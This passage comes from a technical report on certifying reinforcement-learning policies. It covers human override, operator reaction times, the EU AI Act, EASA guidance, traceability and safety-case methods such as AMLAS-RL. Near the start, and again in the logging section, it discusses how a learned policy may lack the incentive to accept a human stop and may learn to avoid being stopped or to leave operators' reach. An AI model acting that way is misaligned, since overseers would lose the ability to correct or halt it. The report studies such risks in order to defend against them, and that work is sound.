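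The main objection to relying on a robot's uncertainty to make it accept human override is that a wrongly designed robot may not be uncertain enough. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and stopping 0. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, and expects the person to make the wrong choice one time in ten, acting is worth 9 and letting the person decide is worth 8.5. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that mistakes in the robot's model of human values can remove its reason to obey. The override would then fail in the cases where the design was faulty. Most trained policies maximise a fixed reward and have no such uncertainty. For certification, the stop control should therefore work through separate hardware or software that the policy cannot influence, whatever incentives training has created.

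### Whether a person can react in time

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers need to take over from an automated car. They had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles an hour, sometimes watching the road and sometimes reading. At intervals the car prompted them to take over, with no emergency and no deadline. The median time was about 4.5 seconds when they were watching the road and about 6 seconds when they were reading, and individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

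Drivers would probably hurry more in an emergency. But the car signaled when to act, and a driver can resume control without understanding the situation. A supervisor who has to notice the problem without an alarm may need much longer. The spread of response times matters more than the median because a safety requirement has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones.

A timing budget shows whether a person can prevent a particular harm. Suppose a fault makes InnoCube's policy command full torque with the wheel at rest, while an operator is watching live data. The wheel reaches its momentum limit after 15 seconds. The other times in the table are assumptions, including the backup controller's three seconds from the previous section.

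| Stage | Time used |
|---|---|
| Wheel reaches an alarm level of 10 millinewton-metre-seconds | 5 s |
| Alarm reaches the operator's screen | 1 s |
| Command travels back to the satellite | 1 s |
| Backup controller takes effect | 3 s |
| Left for the operator to notice, understand and act | 5 s |

Five seconds is barely more than the median response time of a driver who was already watching the road. The operator's task is less familiar, so many override attempts would come too late, and none would arrive in time while the satellite is out of radio contact. An automatic monitor must handle this hazard. The operator can be responsible for slower ones, such as a battery that runs down over half an hour while the satellite is in contact.

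Practice also affects how well human override works. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites *Flying the Needles*, in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to practise, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests a problem for any design that relies on a person to take over from a policy that rarely fails, because the supervisor gets less practice as the policy improves.

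Supervisors may also trust the system too much to intervene. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of human oversight, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Of the errors they made with AI assistance, 45.5 per cent were due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Because this figure is a share of errors, it does not show that the assistance made the clinicians perform worse overall, but it suggests that a working override can go unused when the machine is wrong.

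### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee the systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the design must let them stop the system and ignore or overrule its output. It must also enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and guard against automation bias. The stop procedure must halt the system in a safe state.

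*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Article 14 binds the provider, who develops the system, while Article 26 requires the deployer, who uses it, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and enough authority to act. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, systems must "where appropriate" have built-in constraints that they cannot override and that ensure they respond to human intervention. The commentary interprets this wording as a sign that lawmakers did not mean to require such constraints in every high-risk system.

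Article 14 sets no time limit or success rate, so a provider could point to a stop button and a training course, and an assessor would have no figure to test them against. The timing budget above gives such a figure for one hazard, but other hazards will need their own.

### EASA's levels

EASA classifies AI in aviation by how authority is divided between the system and its human user. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. The table is based on the 2024 edition of EASA's concept paper on machine learning.

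| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Sorting incoming information |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose an action | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
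| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, after an alert | A drone in a fleet whose operator can end its flight |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0, in which AI processes information in the background with no link to decisions.

EASA calls control "directed" at Level 2A, where the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under "supervised" control at Level 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions relatively independently. "Safeguarded" control at Level 3A allows an override only where safety or security requires it, and if the system fails to raise an alert, the user may have no reason to look. The system's highest capability determines its level, so a developer cannot claim a lower level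 on the grounds that pilots usually supervise more closely. When the level is in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher one.

In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition of the guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and RL, and covers operations in which the user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft, describes two new forms of oversight. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes only after an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent technical system takes over the human's monitoring role.

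According to the post, remote and delegated oversight are both meant to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight fits its wording well enough. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because Article 14 refers to oversight by natural persons, and a technical system that watches another one is closer to run-time assurance. The best argument for delegated oversight is that people choose the limits in advance and can withdraw the system from service. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* makes a related argument about AI agents, whose actions people cannot effectively oversee just by reacting, and concludes that anticipatory oversight by the deployer is compatible with Article 14. But people who set limits in advance cannot respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, which was the main reason for wanting a human override. A developer who relies on delegated oversight should therefore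 claim credit for an automatic monitor, not for a person.

### Turning override into a requirement

EASA warns in its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An override requirement can make that question testable by starting from a hazard and the time available to intervene. It should state who can intervene and how many systems that person watches. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each drone raises an alarm once in ten hours, and each alarm takes three minutes to handle. About one alarm in ten will arrive while the operator is busy with another.

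The requirement should also define the safe state, since stopping is not safe everywhere, and set separate time limits for the person's response and the machine's. A requirement for the warehouse robot, with invented figures, might read: "Any trained worker on the floor can stop the robot. Workers press a stop button within 4 seconds of a visible fault in at least 95 per cent of cases, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The robot comes to rest, still holding its load, within 1 second of the press." At 1 metre a second, the robot could travel up to 5 metres after the fault appeared, so this override could not protect anyone closer than that.

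Demonstrating the 95 per cent figure takes 59 drills without a failure. The drills should come without warning during ordinary shifts, because people who expect a fault react faster. Repeating some of them regularly would show whether skills are fading.

The stop button needs frequent testing because a fault can go unnoticed until somebody presses it. If a stop circuit fails on average once in 1,000 hours and staff test it every 100 hours, it will have an undetected fault about 5 per cent of the time. Testing it every 10 hours cuts that to about 0.5 per cent.

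For each intervention, the log should record the time, the person, the reason, the state of the system, the action the policy proposed and the action the machine carried out. Developers need both actions for retraining, because if the log pairs the proposed action "carry box" with the zero reward that followed a forced stop, even Q-learning will underrate carrying boxes. The log should also mark whether the person meant the intervention as a stop or a correction, so that developers can train on the corrections without teaching the policy to avoid being stopped.

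Since the proofs do not cover most modern algorithms, developers should also test for distortion after each retraining. They could run the old and new warehouse policies in simulated dry weather, with nobody interrupting, and compare how often each goes outside. If the new policy makes fewer trips, the developers should find out before releasing it whether the rainy-day shutdowns are the cause. A similar test could measure how often a policy takes the machine out of radio range or away from the people who can stop it.

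## Traceability and the safety case

A log of human interventions is useful only if developers can connect each entry to the policy that was running at the time, and that policy to its training and tests. Traceability is the ability to follow such links from a hazard to a requirement, a design choice and a piece of evidence, and back again.

DO-178C requires forward tracing, from requirements to code, and backward tracing, from code to requirements. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains, code that no requirement calls for is a certification finding even if it works correctly. RL also needs tracing in both directions, but its chain includes items that conventional software lacks, such as a reward function.

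| Item | What to record | What the record makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An identifier and the harm it can lead to | Finding hazards without a requirement |
| Requirement | The quantity, limit, probability, conditions and hazard | Finding requirements without a test |
| Reward and cost | The formula as the computer ran it, with a reason for each term | Checking that each penalty matches a hazard |
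| Simulator | The version, settings and ranges of varied parameters | Finding every result that a simulator fault affects |
| Random seeds | The starting number for each random sequence | Repeating a run that went wrong |
| Training log | The code version, settings, progress and abandoned runs | Seeing how many candidates the developers tried |
| Policy file | A fingerprint of the weights | Confirming that the installed policy is the tested one |
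| Tests | The starting conditions and outcome of every trial | Rechecking results if a requirement changes |
| Field data | The policy version, observations and actions | Tracing an incident back to a hazard |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the policy file. Changing a single weight changes the code, so an engineer can use it to check whether the file on a vehicle is the one named in the test report.

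EASA expects a similar history for supervised learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) says developers should document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs to the deployed file, so that auditors can find the cause of an anomaly. RL has no fixed dataset to archive. The nearest equivalent is to keep the simulator, the seeds and copies of the policy from different points in training, so that someone can regenerate the agent's experience. This works only if the software and hardware also behave as they did the first time.

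Links show which evidence belongs to which requirement, and a safety case is the argument that this evidence is good enough. For example, a claim that a robot rarely hits anything might rest on a test report, reasons to think the tests resemble the robot's workplace, and a matching fingerprint. If the fingerprint doesn't match, an assessor can see which claims are no longer supported.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

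AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning component. The original version is for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts it to RL as AMLAS-RL. At the end of each of its six stages, the developers write an argument by filling in a template with the evidence from that stage.

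The paper's example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

In stage 1, the developers agree on the system's safety requirements. A hazard and operability study, in which experts consider how an operation could deviate from what was intended, found that a total of around 20 timesteps in unsafe zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. Collisions are dangerous partly because someone has to retrieve the damaged vehicle. The team required the vehicle to reach the goal with energy left in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10 per cent of missions.

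Stage 2 translates these into requirements for the learned component. For an object detector, this might mean working out an acceptable rate of missed objects. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. The team also marks the zone and collision limits as likely to conflict with reaching the goal, which warns the reward designers about the trade-offs.

In stage 3, AMLAS-RL replaces the usual dataset with three plans. The training plan calls for 500 episodes with randomly placed objects. An episode may last 500 timesteps, twice as long as the energy supply allows, and the plan's stated reason is to encourage exploration. The internal test plan calls for 1,000 random trials. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. This plan calls for 500 random trials, 250 trials that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle,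 and a simplified mathematical model built from another 5,000 trials.

In stage 4, the developers train the policy, which reads 48 distance measurements and sets the speeds of the two wheels. They record the network's design, the software libraries, the reward and any cost function in a development log. They may train several candidates, even with different rewards, and submit whichever does best in the internal tests. The log should also include the rejected candidates, because picking the best of many inflates the winner's score.

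In stage 5, the independent team carries out its plan. The last column comes from model checking, in which a program calculates probabilities from the mathematical model.

| Outcome | Requirement | Development tests | General verification | Started near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Timesteps in unsafe zones (mean) | At most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
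| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers had judged the vehicle good enough to pass on, but it missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. The paper concludes that the team should go back to stage 3 and reconsider all three plans. Keeping the verification plan secret probably helped, because developers who knew about the 250 difficult starts could have trained for them.

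Stage 6 would test the policy within the complete delivery system and start an erroneous-behaviour log. For RL, this log must record sequences of states and actions, because the cause of a crash may occur many steps earlier. The vehicle never reached stage 6. The example took place entirely in simulation, and the team assumed that the simulator modelled the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. The team plans to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

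### Whether the results support the requirements

Every requirement in the example has a test result next to it, but some of the results are weak evidence. The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, whereas 15.94 is a mean. About three-quarters of the missions could have exceeded the limit and still produced that mean, if each of those spent 21 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent none. The developers should have counted the missions that went over 20. The mean of 23.48 near the obstacle is more informative, because a mean can't exceed 20 unless at least one mission does.

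The vehicle succeeded in 602 of 1,000 trials, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 57 to 63 per cent, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60. It would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the requirement. Its success rate near the obstacle was 57.6 per cent, with an interval of about 51 to 64 per cent, which does not establish that it does worse there. Rejecting the vehicle was still right, because the developer has to show that it meets the requirement.

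The evidence on collisions is the strongest. The general verification trials included 27 collisions in 500 missions, far fewer than the 50 the requirement allows. Near the obstacle there were 19 collisions in 250 missions, which is less convincing because a vehicle that collided in exactly 10 per cent of missions would have 19 or fewer collisions in about 12 per cent of such tests.

The figures also indicate that many development trials left the vehicle stranded, a possible hazard that the requirements barely cover. About 32 per cent of the trials ended with neither a success nor a collision, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only 89 of the 250 units on average, so the policy may be getting stuck or driving in circles in these trials. The 60 per cent requirement permits this, and the paper discusses the danger of recovery only for damaged vehicles.

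### Mistakes that a traceability check can catch

Following the links in the example also turns up several mistakes in the published paper.

| Link | Published version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | The hazard study refers to cumulative time in unsafe zones, but the requirement omits "cumulative" | Several visits of 20 timesteps each might seem to comply |
| Requirement to formal property | The codes for "goal" and "collision" have changed places | The property demands collisions |
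| Hazard to reward | The penalties have the wrong sign | The formula rewards collisions |
| Scenario to notation | Eight unsafe zones, numbered 0 to 8 | The numbering gives nine |
| Test plan to result | 7.56 per cent of 1,000 trials | That would be 75.6 collisions |

The verification team's model uses a number $m$ for the state of the mission, where 2 means a collision and 3 means that the vehicle has reached the goal. The two properties for the model checker are

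$$C1:\ P[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad\qquad C2:\ P[m=3] \le 0.1$$

As published, $C1$ requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60 per cent of missions, and $C2$ allows it to reach the goal in at most 10 per cent. A vehicle that nearly always crashed would pass both checks, and the real vehicle would fail both.

The reward formula, $R_t = r_t - c_t$, subtracts a cost $c_t$ from $r_t$, the reward for getting closer to the goal. But the paper gives the cost as −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 in a collision, so subtracting it would increase the reward by 10 when the agent hits the obstacle.

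The reported results fit the intended meanings, so the team presumably wrote correct programs and made the errors when writing the paper. An assessor who had only the documents could not be sure of this, which is a good reason to generate the certification record from the code that ran instead of retyping formulas. Two quick tests would also have exposed the errors. An engineer could give the reward function a collision and check that the reward falls. The engineer could also give the model checker an invented mission that ends at the goal and check that $C1$ counts it as a success.

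### Deriving hazards with RL-STPA

AMLAS-RL assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves it to the wider safety case to justify them. *RL-STPA* is more useful for finding the hazards. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures to control a system adequately, which can happen even when no part has broken.

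The analysis begins with losses that people want to prevent and works towards the design. For the paper's delivery drone, one chain of links runs as follows:

- loss: the drone is damaged or destroyed;
- hazard: it comes too close to an obstacle;
- constraint: it must stay at least 0.25 metres away;
- unsafe action: it steers away too weakly;
- loss scenario: this happens in wind of 9 metres a second;
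- countermeasure: train the policy in stronger wind.

In ordinary STPA, analysts examine each command in a diagram of the control system. A learned policy has no such diagram, so in RL-STPA they divide the mission into phases, such as obstacle avoidance and landing. For each phase, they consider what would happen if the policy failed to act, acted unnecessarily or at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.

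The team trained the drone for 20 million timesteps in simulation and tested the avoidance phase in sets of 20 flights. The success rate was 90 per cent with a cluster of three trees in still air, and 40 per cent with one tree and wind of 18 metres a second. The drone broke the 0.25-metre constraint even in the flights past a single tree in still air, all of which counted as successes.

This further weakens the paper's conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in light wind, because the drone violated a safety constraint in the easiest conditions. The paper lists three hazards, but both of its constraints concern separation from obstacles. A forward trace would have shown that the other two hazards, failing to reach the destination and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre, have no constraint.

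The team changed the reward and added 3 million timesteps of training at each wind level, but did not report how the retrained drone performed. The team acknowledges that the method can miss rare failures and that it relies on experts to divide up the mission.

### Questions in place of claims

People who write a safety case may look mainly for evidence that confirms their claims. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework designed to counter this. It is built around 17 questions about readiness for the real world, risk management and human control. Developers must support each answer with evidence, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own justification.

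Three experts tried the questions on their own projects. Two projects involved small drones. In one, the drone was learning to avoid obstacles and keep its distance from other drones, and in the other, to save battery power and plan routes. The third project involved small ground vehicles. All three experts had helped to revise the framework, so this was not an independent trial.

Their answers varied in quality. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar conditions, one expert named a statistical measure of distance from the training data and described alarm thresholds. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The published table still marks this answer with a tick and a question mark. An assessor should accept only answers that link to a test result or a design document.

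The questions can expose gaps that would not show up in a set of claims. When asked what information the human overseer would receive, the expert on ground vehicles replied that nobody would oversee the vehicles in service. That would matter a great deal to anyone relying on human override. Dearstyne and colleagues did not measure whether the framework made any of the systems safer, so for now it is best used as an aid to design reviews.

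### Systems that keep learning

The safety case in AMLAS-RL concerns a policy that developers test before it enters service. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) considers systems that continue to learn, whose decisions may therefore change, making evidence about the earlier policy out of date.

The safety argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams how claims connect to supporting claims, context and evidence. The main claim is that the system is acceptably safe in a defined environment. Four supporting claims cover the system's possible conditions: operating safely, changing its behaviour safely, moving safely towards a fail-safe state, or already being in that state.

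The second claim is the hardest to support because it requires that no change introduce new hazardous behaviour. Suppose the delivery vehicle learned from each day's missions. Its operators could leave the old policy in control overnight, run the new one through a fixed set of tests, and install it only if it passed. That would mean repeating much of the verification every night, and the tests would still cover only known hazards.

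Bragg and Habli also want the system to monitor leading indicators, which are measurements that give warning before an accident. For the vehicle, one might be a steady fall in its average distance from obstacles. They discuss whether an RL system could update its own safety case, an idea they call highly contentious. The obvious objection is that the system under assessment would supply both the claims and the evidence, leaving no independent check.

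The paper offers the argument as a starting point. It does not apply the argument to a real system, and the evidence for the four claims is outside its scope.

### Tracing requirements to network weights

Even with these methods, individual network weights do not correspond to requirements. For that reason, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2023) called traceability objectives "irrelevant" for neural networks in a presentation on certifying machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation about a planned aviation standard, raises the narrower concern that a machine develops the low-level design, which is not directly traceable to what the system needs to do.

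The objection is correct about weights, but the other links still matter. None of the mistakes in the delivery-vehicle paper involved a weight, and engineers could have found them all by comparing documents. Other evidence can also show much of what forward tracing would show.

One proposed substitute is the ODD. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes the planned standard as moving from complete requirements to a complete ODD, and from tracing code to tracing the history of the data and model. Requirements then link to declared conditions, which link to the training and test data that cover them.

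*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the links on a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The paper starts with conditions for the whole system, including altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical speeds of up to 5,000 feet a minute. The network that gives vertical advice needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft and looks at most 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft approaching each other at the maximum vertical speed close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so the network's ODD covers height differences of up to 10,000 feet either way. A reviewer can repeat this calculation and then check that the training data covers the range.

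Declaring the conditions also makes doubtful assumptions easier to spot. One row of the table gives the pilot's reaction time as zero seconds, but at full closing speed, a pilot who took five seconds to respond would lose more than 800 feet of separation.

Gaps in the list of conditions weaken the substitute. Werner and colleagues criticise an earlier ODD for a similar system because it left out the type of aircraft, so data from helicopters could have entered the training set. Their own table can't express conditions that depend on one another or change over time. RL adds another difficulty. The ODD can specify the size of the obstacle, but how often the delivery vehicle ends up beside it depends on how the vehicle drives.

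Developers can also write requirements by working backwards from possible failures of the network. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, does this for a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. Small variations in an image might mislead the network, so one requirement is that the training data include all known variations of that kind. The network will still sometimes be wrong, so the design has three separate camera systems, and the flight computer must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. Developers can trace both requirements to a possible failure without tracing them to individual weights in the network. The study covers only supervised learning. Also, three networks that share a flaw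 in their training could agree on a wrong answer.

These substitutes do much less to reveal functions that no requirement calls for. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* gives the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Such a vehicle could meet all three requirements throughout its ODD. In conventional software, a reviewer would find the code for reversing and ask which requirement it served, but nobody can review weights this way.

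Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, recommends run-time assurance with a backup developed under existing standards. Engineers can trace every line of the backup, but the monitor would not react to reversing unless someone had thought to write a rule about it. People therefore also need to watch recordings of complete missions, including successful ones, and look for behaviour that no requirement explains.

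## What regulators and standards bodies say about reinforcement learning

No authority has accepted AMLAS-RL as a means of compliance, so a developer could follow every stage of it and still have no certificate. Regulators and standards bodies have written mainly about supervised learning and have only recently begun to include RL in their drafts. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

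| Document | Status | Legal force | Coverage of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | None | Acknowledged, not fully addressed |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | None until adopted | Left for later |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026 | None | Included |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | None unless authorities accept it | Left for a second issue |
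| Industry report on RL and ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due in June 2027 | None | Its whole subject |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | None | No detailed rules for any type of AI |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | Binding | Falls under a general definition of AI |

### EASA's concept papers and first rule proposal

EASA uses concept papers to show applicants what it may ask of them before formal rules exist. In Issue 02, EASA warns that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still cite it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a certification question for one project. By May 2023, EASA was applying its earlier concept papers to projects through special conditions, extra requirements for features that the ordinary rules do not address. Bezzecchi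 and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

Issue 02 gives RL developers little guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA regards RL as more complex than supervised learning and will at first accept only components trained by offline supervised learning, and none at assurance level A or B. "Offline" means that training ends before the system enters service. A policy like InnoCube's, with weights fixed before use, is offline but fails the condition because its training was not supervised.

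Some of the objectives in the concept papers would also be hard to apply to RL. Applicants must show that the labels in their data are correct, but RL data has no labels. They must also give a numerical bound on how much worse the model might perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. A detector's inputs stay much the same after retraining, but a retrained policy visits different states, so the developer may need a new bound after each retraining.

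EASA published its first AI rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI that assists people or works with them. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data), and that EASA will extend the framework to RL in future. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

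EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, shows that the rulemaking started from Issue 02. EASA must therefore first finish its guidance on RL and then amend the rules to include it.

EASA's guidance is further along. The draft third edition of its concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out on 3 June 2026 and was open for comments until 12 August. It adds RL and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA says it is the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap and that a consolidation phase will follow.

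According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts in the draft that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, so it aims for "bounded and managed uncertainty" instead of complete proof. Developers must show that their training data, scenarios or knowledge base are correct, complete and representative, and that the system copes with situations it has not met before. Scenarios presumably matter most for RL, where developers design situations for the agent to practise in. An assessor could ask for the list of scenarios and look for gaps. Objectives for RL also need to cover the reward function, because good scenarios cannot correct one that favours unsafe behaviour.

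### The joint aviation standard

DO-178C is a means of compliance in both Europe and the United States because an international committee wrote it and both authorities accepted it. The standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, want to do the same for machine learning. Their joint committee, set up in 2019, is drafting a standard called ED-324/ARP6983.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE expected to publish the standard in June 2026. The first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's WG-114 web page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

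The first issue will cover only supervised learning in models that don't change in service. It will apply only up to assurance level C, so an applicant whose hazard assessment calls for level A or B cannot use it. The committee presents these limits as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. It intends to cover RL in a second issue, but first plans a separate report on RL that will examine where the first issue falls short. The target date for the report is 30 June 2027.

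The first issue of the standard will have taken about seven years if it appears on time. If the second issue takes as long, counting from the gap report, it will arrive in 2034. The committee may well work faster on the second issue, because it can reuse the first issue's structure, including the treatment of a learned model and the associated data processing as a single unit for assurance.

The committee's presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds, a working assumption that will need more thought. It makes some sense for a detector, where a missed runway is both a performance failure and a safety failure. In RL, however, performance usually means average return, which can hide rare disasters, so the committee would have to specify in the second issue which measure the threshold applies to.

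### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began looking at machine learning in aircraft around 2021, somewhat later than EASA. It is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. An applicant proposes a real system and agrees with the FAA on how to show that it meets the existing regulations. They record the agreement in an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins deliberately chose an undemanding case, in which the function only advises the pilot and the assurance level is D, the second lowest. The company submitted descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts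 this type of evidence as a means of compliance for the network. The network still had to meet all the requirements that conventional software would face.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It intends to approve learned AI first. A frozen RL policy counts as learned AI, even though EASA's initial conditions exclude it. An applicant could therefore in principle approach the FAA with one now, preferably for a low-risk function.

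The applicant would still have trouble supplying the evidence. The FAA has told the industry that it wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the finished model. The table shows how each might apply to a policy. The last column is a suggestion and does not come from the FAA.

| Characteristic | FAA's meaning | Possible meaning for an RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected output in the data | No direct equivalent, since there is no expected action |
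| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | Whole sequences of actions inside and outside the ODD |
| Expected error | Statistical error in use | Probability of breaking a stated constraint |
| Confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | Confidence that this probability is below its limit |
| Sensitivity | Change in output for a small change in input | Change in the whole trajectory, since small differences can grow |
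| Data completeness | Data covers the valid inputs | Training and tests cover the states that the policy reaches |

Five of the six have a workable counterpart, which suggests that evaluating the finished product may suit RL better than EASA's emphasis on data. The FAA has also criticised the draft joint standard for focusing on the development process instead of the deployed model.

Under the case-by-case approach, each agreement covers one type of project, so a second company may not know what the first had to prove. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore ask both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses. They also warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that could keep it off the market. EASA worries that the joint standard will come too late for its rulemaking. It will recognise the standard only if the content reflects wide industry practice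 and experience from real projects, but there is hardly any such experience with RL.

### Road vehicles and industrial machinery

The main safety standards in other industries are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They apply to systems built with any technique, including those that use a learned policy.

| Standard | Field | Edition | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry | Second, 2010 | Development methods that match the safety integrity level |
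| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Second, 2018 | The same approach, adapted to vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that work as designed but cause harm | First, 2022 | A search for conditions that trigger hazards |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | First, 2020, since revised | A complete safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 | Safety requirements and an argument for the AI component |
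| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | First, 2024 | No requirements; describes risks and methods |

None of the six gives a complete procedure for assuring an RL policy. IEC 61508 predates the rise of deep RL, and its software part advises against using AI for fault correction at every safety integrity level except the lowest. ISO/PAS 8800 is the most specific to AI and covers datasets at length. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs.

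ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are probably the most useful standards for an RL developer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as the simulated cars blocking the slip road. The templates from AMLAS-RL could form part of a UL 4600 safety case. But neither standard specifies how closely a simulator must match reality or how many trials are enough, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same policy.

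### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law and applies to RL without special provisions. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A policy that turns sensor readings into motor commands fits this definition. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed reinforcement learning in an annex of techniques, but legislators later replaced the annex with the general definition. The Act still mentions reinforcement learning in a recital about how developers train general-purpose models.

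The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists safety components in critical infrastructure and in products among these systems, with robot-assisted surgery as an example. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. The Act also sets quality criteria for training, validation and test datasets, but it does not explain how to apply them when a simulator generates the data during training, as in most RL.

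Providers would normally turn to harmonised standards for this detail. A system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing these standards, but the standards were not ready for the original deadline of August 2026, so legislators changed it. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

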